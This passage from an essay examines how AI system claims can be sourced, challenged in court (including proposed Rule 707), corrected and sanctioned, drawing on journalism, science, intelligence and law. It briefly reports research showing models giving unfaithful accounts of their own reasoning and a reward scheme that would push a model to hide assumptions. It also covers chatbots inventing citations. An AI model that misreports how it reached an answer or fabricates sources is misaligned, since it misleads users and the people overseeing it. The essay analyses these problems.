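These labels would also miss some of what went wrong in the TikTok study. "The bridge is a danger to drivers" copies Ortiz's words, so a grader could accept it as a quotation even though it presents an opinion as fact. The scheme has no label for assumptions either, and this can distort training. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, trained a model that uses tools such as calculators and text recognition with the reward

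reward = answer correct × all labels valid × (w₀ + w × share of tool calls cited)

where the first two factors are 0 or 1, and w₀ and w are fixed weights. The share of traceable output rose from 77.5 to 93.6 percent compared with the same model before reward training, and answers became more accurate. But each sentence must cite at least one tool result. An assistant that honestly stated an assumption with no source would earn nothing, so it would do better to leave the assumption out.

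### Whether the label matches how the model reached the sentence

A valid label can still misdescribe how the model arrived at its sentence. For GenProve's training data, GPT-4o labeled existing sentences. For TRACER's training data, a model that had been given the correct answer wrote both the explanation and the labels. The labels therefore show how a sentence could follow from a source, which may differ from how the trained model produces it. Yu and colleagues removed each piece of cited evidence from their examples and discarded those where nothing changed, but their reward doesn't repeat this test on the model's new answers.

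Models can also mix retrieved and remembered information without marking which is which. In Hagar, Diakopoulos and Gilbert's *On-Premise AI for the Newsroom* (2025), the small model GPT-OSS 20B searched two document collections, and all its citations pointed to real passages. On the environmental impact of AI, a familiar topic, it often mentioned documents and facts it had not found in its search. It rarely did this with papers about a Scottish golf course. A "reported" label on a remembered fact would be false even if a retrieved document happened to support it.

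Some evidence suggests that models keep track of where an answer came from. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave four models a one-sentence document and a simple question, then asked whether the answer had come from the document or from the model's own knowledge. Models store intermediate results for each token they process, and the researchers edited these after the model had answered. Removing or replacing the stored results for the document never changed what the model reported. When the researchers swapped in the results for the question and answer from a run with a different kind of document, the report always changed to match that run, even though the answer was worded identically in both.

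The models' reports thus depended on a trace left while they were answering, rather than on rereading the document. But the trace may record only that the document contained the answer, not that the model used it. A model that can already name the capital of France will still report that the answer came from the document if the document names Paris. The experiments also left out runs in which the model's original report differed from the expected one, so they don't show how often the models' reports are right.

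Long conversations may make it harder for an assistant to track what it read and what it inferred. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), six models identified where an item came from almost perfectly when tested on one item at a time, but after a delay they were more accurate about outside material than about their own. An assistant in a long research session might therefore label its own earlier conclusion as something it had read. Labeling each sentence as reported or inferred while writing it should reduce this risk.

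Developers can also make the "reported" label more dependable by having the assistant select source sentences before it writes. *Where did you get that?* (B, Conroy and colleagues, 2025) explores a method for analysts in which software first selects sentences from the sources and then paraphrases them. If the assistant starts by selecting the report's sentence about the girders, its own sentence can be traced to that source, though the paraphrase could still drop a speaker's name. The method can't supply the reason for the closure, because no sentence in the report gives one.

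## Opening the claim to challenge: cross-examination, disclosed methods and checking

The assistant can tell the resident that the cracks are "probably" why the bridge is shut, and that this is its own inference. The resident may still wonder whether the inference is sound. All four professions expect claims to be made in a form that other people can test. The speaker has to provide enough material to test the claim, and someone else needs the skill, the time and a reason to do it.

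### Who does the testing

In court, the opposing lawyer tests the claim. Suppose the injured driver calls an engineer who testifies that the cracks are older than the accident. The town's lawyer can ask her how she dated them, who is paying her, and why she reached a different view of a similar bridge last year. The jury hears her answers, and the town's lawyer gains if they are weak.

At The New Yorker and some other magazines, a fact-checker goes through a story line by line with the reporter's notes, recordings and documents, and phones the sources. This works poorly if the reporter has made up the notes. In 2018 the German magazine Der Spiegel, which had one of the world's largest fact-checking departments, admitted that its reporter Claas Relotius had invented people and scenes for years. Juan Moreno, who had shared a byline with Relotius, exposed the fraud by tracking down two men Relotius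 had quoted at length, both of whom said they had never met him.

In intelligence agencies, other analysts and supervisors review a draft before it goes out, and citations let them trace each judgment to its sources. Reviewers also need the power to stop a draft. Before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented Curveball's story to the United Nations in February 2003, the only American intelligence official who had met Curveball read a draft of the speech and questioned his reliability in an email. A CIA manager replied that the war would happen whatever Curveball had said.

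In science, referees judge whether a paper's methods support its conclusions, usually without seeing the raw data. In May 2020, The Lancet published a peer-reviewed study of the drug hydroxychloroquine, reportedly based on the records of 96,000 Covid-19 patients. Outside researchers then noticed implausible numbers, the company that held the records refused to show them to auditors, and three of the four authors retracted the paper within two weeks. A second laboratory can test a finding more thoroughly than referees can by repeating the study, if the paper describes the methods in enough detail.

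### What an expert has to show

American courts set extra requirements for expert witnesses because jurors can't easily tell a sound technical opinion from a bad one. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party that calls an expert must show the judge that four things are more likely than not: the expert's knowledge will help the jury, the testimony is based on sufficient facts or data, the expert used reliable principles and methods, and the expert applied them reliably to the case.

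The third requirement goes back to *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which two families blamed a nausea drug for their children's birth defects. The Supreme Court told judges to examine an expert's method and suggested that they consider:

- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so
- whether other experts have reviewed it and a journal has published it
- its known or potential error rate
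- whether there are standards for applying it
- whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it

The Court called its list flexible, and in 1999 it extended the approach to engineers and other experts who aren't scientists. If the driver's engineer dated the cracks from the depth of the rust, the judge could ask whether anyone had tested the method on cracks of known age, and how far off its dates were.

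The Sixth Amendment also gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them, and in *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009) the Supreme Court applied this right to laboratory analysts. Prosecutors had offered sworn certificates that a substance was cocaine, without calling the analysts who had tested it. The certificates didn't identify the tests. Five of the nine justices rejected the prosecution's argument that neutral scientific testing needs no cross-examination, partly because questioning can expose an incompetent analyst as well as a dishonest one. The dissenters feared that analysts would spend their time in court instead of the laboratory.

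Prosecutors sometimes had a different analyst give an opinion based on the absent colleague's notes. *Smith v. Arizona* (2024) restricted this. The Court reasoned that if the opinion depends on the notes being true, the jury has to take them as true, so their author is in effect testifying. The defendant can then insist on confronting that author only if the notes are "testimonial", which roughly means that the author made them for use as evidence. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) explains that many lower courts now read the case as barring experts from relying on testimonial reports by absent colleagues. This reading conflicts with Rule 703, which lets experts base opinions on material that the jury is not allowed to hear.

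These decisions require the person who did the work, not someone who only read the result, to answer for it. If an AI system did the work, there may be no such person.

### Proposed Rule 707

Suppose the driver's lawyer uses an AI system instead of the engineer. A clerk uploads photographs of the girders, the system answers that the cracks are at least a year old, and the clerk brings a printout to court. An engineer with the same opinion would have to satisfy Rule 702, but it isn't clear that the printout would have to. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives a starker example from the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who says no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

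The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed Rule 707 to close this gap and published it for comment in August 2025. The first version covered "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert witness. It required such evidence to meet Rule 702's four requirements if the same evidence from a person would count as expert testimony. The draft exempted the output of simple scientific instruments.

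The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. Supporters included the American College of Trial Lawyers, which argued that parties could otherwise use AI to get around the safeguards for human experts. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already offering AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

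Opponents disagreed about what was wrong with the draft. According to the law firm Proskauer, the Justice Department thought Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and the need for a new rule was speculative. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) shared the committee's goals but predicted that the text would encourage unreliable evidence. A rule for AI evidence offered without an expert might look like permission to omit the expert. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that the existing rules already allow AI evidence without an expert. Her reply seems right if the clerk's printout is admissible today, since the draft would only have added conditions.

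Most commenters also found the wording "machine-generated" too broad, and Roth suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead. Testimony published by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) objected to using the vocabulary of human expertise at all and asked for standards written for machines. But the test for AI output would then depend on whether an expert presented it.

In May 2026 the committee settled on a revised text that covers only "artificial intelligence". It keeps the four requirements and adds that the party offering the evidence must give the other side reasonable notice. That party would ordinarily need an expert to explain the system, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate. This rule on experts was a compromise between commenters who wanted to require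 one every time and those who thought good test results should be enough.

The draft note to the rule describes what a judge should examine:

- whether the training data represent the people or things in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- which records the system keeps and deletes, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output
- whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested the system, and whether they and the opponent have access to it
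- whether the opponent has learned as much about the process as a human expert would have to disclose

If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually exclude the output. The party offering it could still get it admitted if an expert describes how the system was trained and proves that its error rate is low. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules acknowledges that the jury might then see the output without anyone to cross-examine. It suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

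The revised draft would need a second round of comments before going further, but the committee decided to consult technology experts first. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a submission from a group of corporations and defense lawyers, describes a symposium planned for October 2026 on whether the rule was necessary. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

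The rule was still only a draft in November 2026. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as moving slowly toward shelving it, amid worries about burdens on lawyers, the speed of technical change and the definition of AI. By contrast, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that a committee in Ontario has drafted rules on AI evidence and expected to have their text in November.

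Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI systems. Courts would then exclude the police officer's testimony about ChatGPT unless an exception applied, as they would if the officer were repeating a bystander. The proposal has the advantage that judges already know the hearsay rules. But several exceptions depend on human circumstances, such as the speaker having had no time to invent a lie, and courts would have to decide how these apply to a program that answers in two seconds.

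The committee has also drafted a rule for deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings or images that look real. A party that calls a video fake would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. Without this requirement, anyone could delay a trial by claiming that a video is fake. The other side would then have to show that the video is more likely than not authentic. The committee is holding this draft in reserve, since only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had faced such a challenge, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026).

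### Questioning a machine

Roth had argued for a broader approach in "Machine Testimony" (Yale Law Journal, 2017). Roth wrote that some machine output resembles testimony because its value depends on whether the source is credible. A machine doesn't forget or lie under pressure, but it can have what Roth called "black box" dangers. Its designers may have built it to give false results, it may present a result misleadingly, or its analysis may be unsound. Courts had treated such output as hearsay, as a physical object or as part of a human expert's method, although these categories were meant for other things.

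In a New York murder case in 2016, one DNA program linked the defendant, Nick Hillary, to DNA from under the victim's fingernail, while another had found no statistical support for a match. The judge excluded the first program's result because the local laboratory had not validated the program for its own use, and Hillary was acquitted. No one could cross-examine either program, but comparing their results raised a doubt that a good cross-examiner would have wanted the court to hear.

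Roth therefore proposed safeguards that don't depend on a witness testifying in court. They include access to the machine before trial, so that the other side can test it with different inputs, disclosure of its earlier results, and, for some kinds of evidence, required corroboration. Roth also argued that a machine can be a "witness" under the Sixth Amendment, and that confrontation should mean a real chance to impeach it. Courts have generally not adopted that view.

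In some respects, a language model is easier to question than a person. An opposing lawyer can ask the inspector the same question once or twice before the judge intervenes, and the inspector will remember the previous answer. A tester can ask the assistant about the bridge a thousand times, in different wordings, starting from the same state each time. The tester can also change a single fact, such as the number of cracked girders in the inspectors' report given to the model, from two to three, and check whether the answer changes to match. This test can't be done on an inspector, who can't forget the bridge and look at a different one under otherwise identical conditions.

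Repeated testing also supplies the error rate that *Daubert* asks about. If a system gives wrong answers with probability e, the chance that it makes no errors in n independent tests is

(1 − e)ⁿ

Setting this to 0.05 gives an e of about 3/n. An examiner who finds no errors in 300 answers can therefore be fairly confident that the system is wrong less than 1 percent of the time. No comparable figure exists for many human experts.

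The figure applies only to questions like the ones in the test. If all 300 were about famous bridges with plenty of news coverage, it is a poor guide to questions about a small town's bridge, which is why one question in the draft note is whether the validation resembled the case at hand. Rerunning a question shows only whether the answer is stable, because an assistant that has learned a newspaper's mistake may repeat it on every run.

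Experts who adopt an AI system's work can still be questioned in the usual way. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* reports on a witness in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit who had used ChatGPT to help write his report.

### Asking a model for its reasons

The resident's most natural challenge is to ask the assistant, "How do you know?", as a cross-examiner asks a witness. The assistant may reply with a plausible story made to fit its first answer, a risk that Marchal and colleagues acknowledge.

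In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway inside the model estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. In another Anthropic experiment that year, researchers slipped hints into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better, but these results show that a model's plausible explanation of its answer is not enough to rely on.

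Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, sets two conditions for when a related kind of statement, a model's claim about whether it is conscious, should count as evidence. The reference condition requires the statement to be about the machine that produced it. The causation condition requires the statement to depend on the state it reports, much as a person's remark about rain is evidence of rain only if the rain is part of why they made it.

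Šekrst traced where models' statements about themselves come from in two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo 2, whose developers have published their training text and intermediate versions. The stock denial of consciousness rarely appeared in the much larger text used for initial training, but was common in the small set of example dialogues chosen for later training. The models' descriptions of themselves also changed with the framing of the question. When asked for its diary, one model described a typical human day, but when asked to play a fictional AI, it wrote as an AI in 12 of 25 entries. Leaving out the formatting that marks whose turn it is to speak had a larger effect than any deliberate rewording.

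The models failed to meet both conditions, so Šekrst concludes that their trained denials of consciousness are no better as evidence than their affirmations. The models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, far fewer than current assistants have, and Šekrst doesn't claim that the measurements answer the question for current assistants. But the conditions can also be applied outside the experiment, to a claim such as "I based the number on the inspectors' report".

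That claim might do better than a claim about consciousness, because someone can check whether it depends on what happened. A tester could run the question twice, once with the report in the model's input and once with only the newspaper story, and ask each time what the answer was based on. If the assistant names the report both times, its explanation fails the causation condition. If the explanation changes correctly across many such tests, it deserves some trust, although the trace that Afendulev and colleagues found might record only that a document contained the answer. It still makes sense to treat the explanation as a lead and look for the evidence in records the model didn't write.

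### What a challenger would need

A software log can provide those records. Unlike Relotius's notes, it doesn't depend on the word of the source under examination. To test the answer about the bridge, a checker would need at least the following:

| Record | What a checker could do with it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and settings | Put the question to the same system again |
| Full prompt, including the company's hidden instructions | See whether the wording favored one answer |
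| Search queries and saved copies of the pages found | Compare the answer with what the model received, even if a page has changed |
| Tool logs, with each request, reply and time | Confirm that the closure service replied "closed", and about the right bridge |
| Test results on similar questions | Estimate how often such answers are wrong |

Without the saved pages, a checker might find an inspection report that has since been corrected and wrongly conclude that the assistant had misread it. The checker also needs the exact model version, because companies regularly update and retire their models, and a rerun on another version tests a different system. Even a rerun with identical settings can produce different words, because the way busy servers group their calculations introduces small numerical differences. A checker should therefore compare many reruns instead of expecting identical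 output.

Source code has been important in disputes over simpler programs. In 2016, a federal judge ordered New York City's medical examiner to let a defense expert inspect the code of its DNA software. The expert found that the program discarded some of the data, which users would not have known. A language model's code would reveal less, because most of the model's behavior comes from billions of learned parameters that nobody can read like instructions. A challenger usually learns more from running tests on the model.

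Companies have reasons to limit disclosure. Prompts can contain users' private information, hidden instructions can be commercially valuable, and detailed logs can help attackers. A court can order that only the parties' experts see the material. An assistant could show ordinary users its searches and tool results but show the company's instructions only to auditors.

A promise to supply records on request probably isn't enough. In 2022, Mirko Gabelica and colleagues reported asking for the data behind 1,792 scientific papers whose authors had said they would share it. In 93 percent of cases, the authors declined or didn't reply. Authors can't later withhold data they have already deposited in a public archive, and an AI company could likewise save the records when its system produces the answer.

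### Whether anyone opens the link

Disclosure does little good if nobody looks, and the evidence suggests that few ordinary users do. The Pew Research Center studied the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google results page contained an AI summary, users clicked a link inside the summary in 1 percent of visits. They clicked ordinary search results in 8 percent of those visits, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without a summary.

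Many of these searches were probably about trivial matters, and some users may have known enough to judge the summary without opening a source. The figures also describe search summaries, not long conversations with an assistant about a medical or legal problem. Still, a rate of 1 percent makes it unlikely that readers routinely verify what they are told.

Citations also affect readers who don't open them. In 2025, Yifan Ding and colleagues showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some chosen at random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, perhaps because they found problems or because people who already had doubts were more likely to check. In a randomized experiment the same year, Haiwen Li and Sinan Aral also found that links raised Americans'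 trust in AI search results, even when the links were wrong or invented.

Critics can fairly object, then, that unchecked citations give only the appearance of accountability. A bad citation may even do more harm than none, because a resident who sees a link after "two girders" is more likely to believe the claim, whether or not the linked page mentions girders.

Defenders of citations reply that not everyone has to check, because a few careful readers can protect the rest. Moreno protected Der Spiegel's readers, and a handful of researchers protected doctors who had read The Lancet. Wikipedia relies on the same idea. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues found in 2020 that only about one in 300 page views led to a click on a reference. But anyone who finds a bad reference can fix it for all later readers.

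The reply depends on many people reading the same text. If each reader of a page has a 1 percent chance of opening a given link, the chance that at least one of 300 readers does so is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

A reader who opens the link must also notice the error and report it. Suppose half of those who open it notice the error, and one in ten of those who notice report it. The chance that each reader reports the error falls to 0.05 percent, and the chance of at least one report from 300 readers falls to about 14 percent. A popular encyclopedia page may have enough readers to make up for this, but the assistant writes a new answer for each resident who asks, so each answer has only one reader.

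Some protection remains because the same errors recur. If a misprint in the newspaper leads the assistant to give 300 residents the wrong number of girders, one resident's complaint could help the other 299. But the company would have to make it easy to complain, take complaints seriously and use its saved records to find the other answers that drew on the same story.

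## Correcting errors and bearing the consequences

If one of the 300 residents complains that the assistant said three girders were cracked instead of two, the assistant can't add a correction under a published story the way a newspaper can.

A correction replaces a particular statement and leaves the rest of the work unchanged. A retraction is a notice to stop relying on the whole work. A sanction is a penalty for the speaker, such as a fine, a suspension or the loss of a job. Corrections and retractions are for people who may have believed the claim, while sanctions mainly give speakers a reason to be more careful.

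### How the professions take back a claim

A newspaper usually corrects a story with a short note that gives the right fact, and withdraws the story if its main claim was false, as the Associated Press did with its story about missiles in Poland. According to Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk*, some news sites instead "scrub" their errors by deleting the story without explanation. People who had already read the story then never learn that it was wrong.

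In 2019, the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) advised scientific journals to choose between correcting and retracting a paper based on whether its main findings are still reliable. If they are, a correction is usually enough. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* describes the 2025 revision, under which editors should publish a retraction as soon as they are convinced that a paper is seriously flawed, even if its authors won't cooperate. If an investigation will take several months, the journal should publish an "expression of concern" in the meantime. Andrew Grey, a researcher who has exposed many faulty papers, objects that the guidelines set no deadline and that a notice can take many months to appear.

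Intelligence analysts also have to explain why a judgment changed, even when the earlier one wasn't a mistake. ODNI's Directive 203 requires them to state whether a major judgment differs from earlier published analysis, and what new information or reasoning led to the change. For example, an analyst who moves the likely reopening of a bridge from autumn to winter would explain that the steel arrived late. An agency can also recall a report, but in the Curveball affair the Pentagon's intelligence service issued a warning about one fabricator without recalling the reports. Articles in the President's Daily Brief continued to use information from a known fabricator months after such a warning.

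Under one federal perjury statute, a witness who lies in court cannot be prosecuted if they admit the lie during the same proceeding. Most courts read the statute as also requiring that the lie has not yet substantially affected the case and is not about to be exposed. Lawyers have a professional duty to correct false statements of fact or law they have made to a judge.

### How often anyone does it

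Philip Meyer and Scott Maier, a journalism professor at the University of Oregon, asked people named in local stories from 22 American newspapers to check those stories. They found at least one factual error in nearly half of them. Porlezza and Russ-Mohl put the share at 61 percent when subjective complaints are included.

Maier then followed 3,600 stories from ten daily papers to see whether the papers corrected their errors. As Slate reported, about 69 percent of the sources replied, and they identified 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories. The papers corrected 23 of those stories, or just under 2 percent. Although 130 sources said they had told the paper about an error, only four corrections followed.

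Maier relied on the sources' own judgment of what was wrong, and most of the errors were minor, such as a wrong age or job title. But even if only one flawed story in ten deserved a correction, and all 23 corrections went to those stories, the papers would still have failed to correct about four in five of them. Nieman Reports adds that most American editors and reporters believed that a correction always follows a detected error.

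The number of corrections is a poor measure of accuracy. After National Public Radio adopted a stricter corrections policy, its corrections page gained nearly as many entries in one month as in the previous two years, which made the network look worse. Comparing AI companies by the errors they admit will likewise make those with stricter policies look worse.

Scientists often keep relying on a claim after a journal has withdrawn it. In 2021, Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider examined 13,252 passages in biomedical papers that cited an article after its retraction, and only 5.4 percent acknowledged the retraction. Some authors had probably finished writing before the notice appeared. Still, most of the people who cited these articles had evidently missed a public notice attached to a permanent document.

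### Why an AI system's errors are harder to correct

The assistant made its claim about three girders in 300 private conversations, so it has no public text to correct, and many of the residents will never reopen the conversation. The company can change the model or its search tool so that the assistant stops repeating the figure, but this helps only people who ask later. The Washington Post's corrections policy commits the paper to correct its errors, "not just to avoid repeating them".

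Even keeping the assistant from repeating an error is difficult. If the newspaper corrects its story, the two websites that copied it may not, and the assistant may retrieve one of the uncorrected copies. If the error came from training, the company can't remove it by deleting a single sentence.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) tested chatbots on fake content and false claims circulating online, including AI-generated images and stories about wars and royal quarrels. It recorded 39 major errors over five months. Chatbots gave false answers before and after the charity published its own checks. Some answered correctly a few days later, but others were still wrong. The errors before publication are easier to excuse, since a search might have found little besides the false claim. The later errors show that publishing a correction doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will find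 it or rely on it.

The figure of 39 is a count, not a failure rate. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots usually rejected the similarly recent false stories it tested.

Retracted papers cause a similar problem. In 2025, Weikuan Gu and colleagues asked GPT-4o questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three. The same year, Mike Thelwall and colleagues had GPT-4o mini assess the quality of 217 retracted or seriously disputed papers, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or the concerns. Both models are old. Unlike them, an assistant that searches can look up each paper in a public list of retractions before citing it.

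### What a duty to correct could require

To correct its errors for the residents as a newspaper does for its readers, a company would need to find the affected answers, tell the people who received them and check that its fix worked.

To find the answers, the company could search its saved records for conversations where the assistant retrieved the newspaper's story. It would then need a judge model to pick out those that repeated the wrong number, because the assistant may have written "three girders" in one and "a third girder also has cracks" in another. If the error came from training, the conversations would have no source in common, and the company would have to search for the claim itself.

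The notice could be a message in the app: "On Tuesday you read here that three girders were cracked. The newspaper we relied on has corrected this to two." It gives the reason for the change, following the practice of Directive 203. The company would have to reserve such messages for errors that matter, since people who get one every day will ignore them. It would also have to verify complaints first, because a business or politician may ask it to "correct" something true.

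Privacy limits what the company can do. To send notices, it must keep conversations and connect them to accounts, which some users will not want. It cannot notify people who deleted their history or used the assistant without an account. For them, it could publish a list of corrected claims without user details, although few people would probably read it.

Last, the company has to retest, and one good answer is weak evidence of a repair. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a separate project in which the charity put the same 22 questions to leading models every day for ten weeks. The models answered many of the questions reliably, but some presented outdated rules as current, and a few were clearly inconsistent from one occasion to the next. If the assistant still says "three" in 30 percent of its answers after the repair, it has a 70 percent chance of passing a single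 test but only about a 3 percent chance of passing ten independent ones.

The company should also rerun the tests whenever it changes the model. Euronews (2025) reported that in NewsGuard's tests, the search assistant Perplexity repeated no false claims in 2024 but repeated them in 46 percent of its answers in August 2025. NewsGuard could not explain the change.

### Invented cases in court filings

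Courts have the most experience with holding people responsible for an AI system's mistakes. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of court decisions about filings with AI-invented material, mostly citations to cases that don't exist. It held 712 cases when Bloomberg covered it in December 2025 (Ochsner, 2025, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*) and 2,334 by November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). A separate British list had reached 76 confirmed or suspected cases by September (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*).

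The total is still growing, but more slowly. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and largely credits better models and tools for the slowdown. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this explanation. Across eight generations of ChatGPT models, the rate of invented citations did not consistently fall, and GPT-5.1 invented them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. Lawyers may be checking more, or their errors may be getting harder to notice. In February the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations and false statements of law (quoted in Calvert, *A Ceaseless Struggle*, 2026). A judge can detect an invented case with one search, but has to read a real one to find that it doesn't say what the lawyer claims.

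Most penalties are modest. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analyzed the database in October. Of 587 American entries that involved a lawyer, 116 recorded a professional sanction and 158 a sum of money, so most recorded neither. The median sum was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204, including awards of the other side's legal fees. Some judges go further. One barred a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 in costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that the state's highest court fined a lawyer in a murder appeal after ChatGPT invented police testimony.

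Judges pay close attention to what lawyers do after someone finds an error. The Fifth Circuit fined one lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. In June 2026, the Ninth Circuit fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months. It said lesser sanctions might have been enough if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologized when they asked to correct their filing. In Delaware, a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules but sanctioned only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

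Courts have also had to decide what counts as a correction. In the Oregon case behind the $110,204 figure, lawyers deleted the invented cases but kept the statements of law that the cases had supposedly supported. The judge called this a cover-up. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but kept the false descriptions of the decisions. An assistant that deletes a bad link but keeps the unsupported sentence makes the same mistake.

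Some invented cases have even appeared in judges' published decisions. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, need a way to label them, because otherwise a lawyer could find an invented case in a genuine decision and cite it again. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) examines this issue.

### Invented references in science

Scientific institutions disagree about how serious an invented reference is. In January 2026, the AI-detection company GPTZero reported finding about 100 invented references in some 50 papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had accepted for its 2025 meeting. The organizers replied that incorrect references don't necessarily invalidate a paper's content. ICLR, another large AI conference, treats invented references as grounds for rejecting a submission without review if the authors used AI extensively without disclosing it.

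The publisher Springer Nature withdrew a 2025 textbook on machine learning after journalists found that many of its references didn't exist. COPE's guidelines now list undisclosed use of AI as misrepresentation that justifies retraction. arXiv, where many scientists post papers before peer review, went further in 2026 and announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions clearly show that they hadn't checked an AI system's output, for example through invented references. After the ban, they may post only papers that a peer-reviewed venue has accepted.

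NeurIPS has a point, because a sound proof stays sound even if one reference is false. But readers can't check most experiments themselves. An invented reference is evidence that the authors didn't read everything they signed, and readers may reasonably wonder what else the authors didn't read.

### Defamation suits

These penalties all fall on people who used an AI system, but a false claim about a named person can harm someone who never used one. In 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and the summary included a false claim that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Riehl soon established that the claim was false and published nothing, but Walters sued OpenAI.

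A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The court found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the claim as fact, because Riehl had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and had reason to doubt the summary. It also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent. Walters conceded that the claim had caused him no loss, and he had not asked for a correction, which Georgia law requires of anyone who seeks punitive damages for defamation.

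Other plaintiffs could still win despite the ruling, because few readers are as suspicious as Riehl and some false claims cost people money. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, alleged in a 2025 suit that customers canceled contracts after Google's AI Overviews falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing it. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 over its chatbot's false claims that he had taken part in the 2021 attack on the Capitol. He had told Meta about the error months earlier and alleged that the chatbot kept defaming him. Meta apologized and settled that August, so no court decided whether ignoring a complaint makes a company liable.

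A German court was less deferential in September 2025, when the regional court in Hamburg provisionally ordered xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false claim about the funding of Campact, a campaign group. Grok had posted the claim publicly from its own X account, which made it easier to treat as the company's statement than an answer in a private conversation would have been. The Full Fact test suggests that xAI may find it hard to guarantee that Grok won't repeat the claim.

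### Whether the user or the provider should pay

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can sanction a model, but a court can fine the person who used it or the company that supplied it. The case for holding only the user responsible is clearest with lawyers. They know how much depends on a citation, can read the case themselves, and are already answerable for filings they sign. Texas has proposed that everyone who signs a filing also vouch that its citations, quotations and descriptions of holdings are not invented. If the provider paid for every invented case, lawyers would have less reason to check. A request to a general-purpose assistant also doesn't always show whether the user will file the answer in court or use it in a short story.

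The record of sanctions is less encouraging. Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, points out that lawyers kept citing invented cases in court filings despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses. Specialist products don't solve the problem either. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a study that found errors in 17 to 33 percent of answers from commercial legal research tools, including some whose makers had advertised them as free of invented material.

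By Vaquill's count, 885 of the 1,492 American entries in Charlotin's database, or 59 percent, involved people who represented themselves. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) notes that these litigants have no access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent a case. It also argues that courts apply sanctions unevenly, after the harm is done, and without changing the conditions that produce the errors. A fine can teach these litigants to check next time, but many will never file another lawsuit.

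The argument for sanctioning users makes even less sense when applied to the residents, who are the victims of the error about the girders. If each of the 300 spent five minutes comparing the answer with the inspectors' report, together they would spend 25 hours catching a mistake that the company could fix once. Walters could not have checked anything, because the false claim appeared in someone else's conversation. The warnings that helped OpenAI in court were addressed to Riehl, and Walters had never agreed to them.

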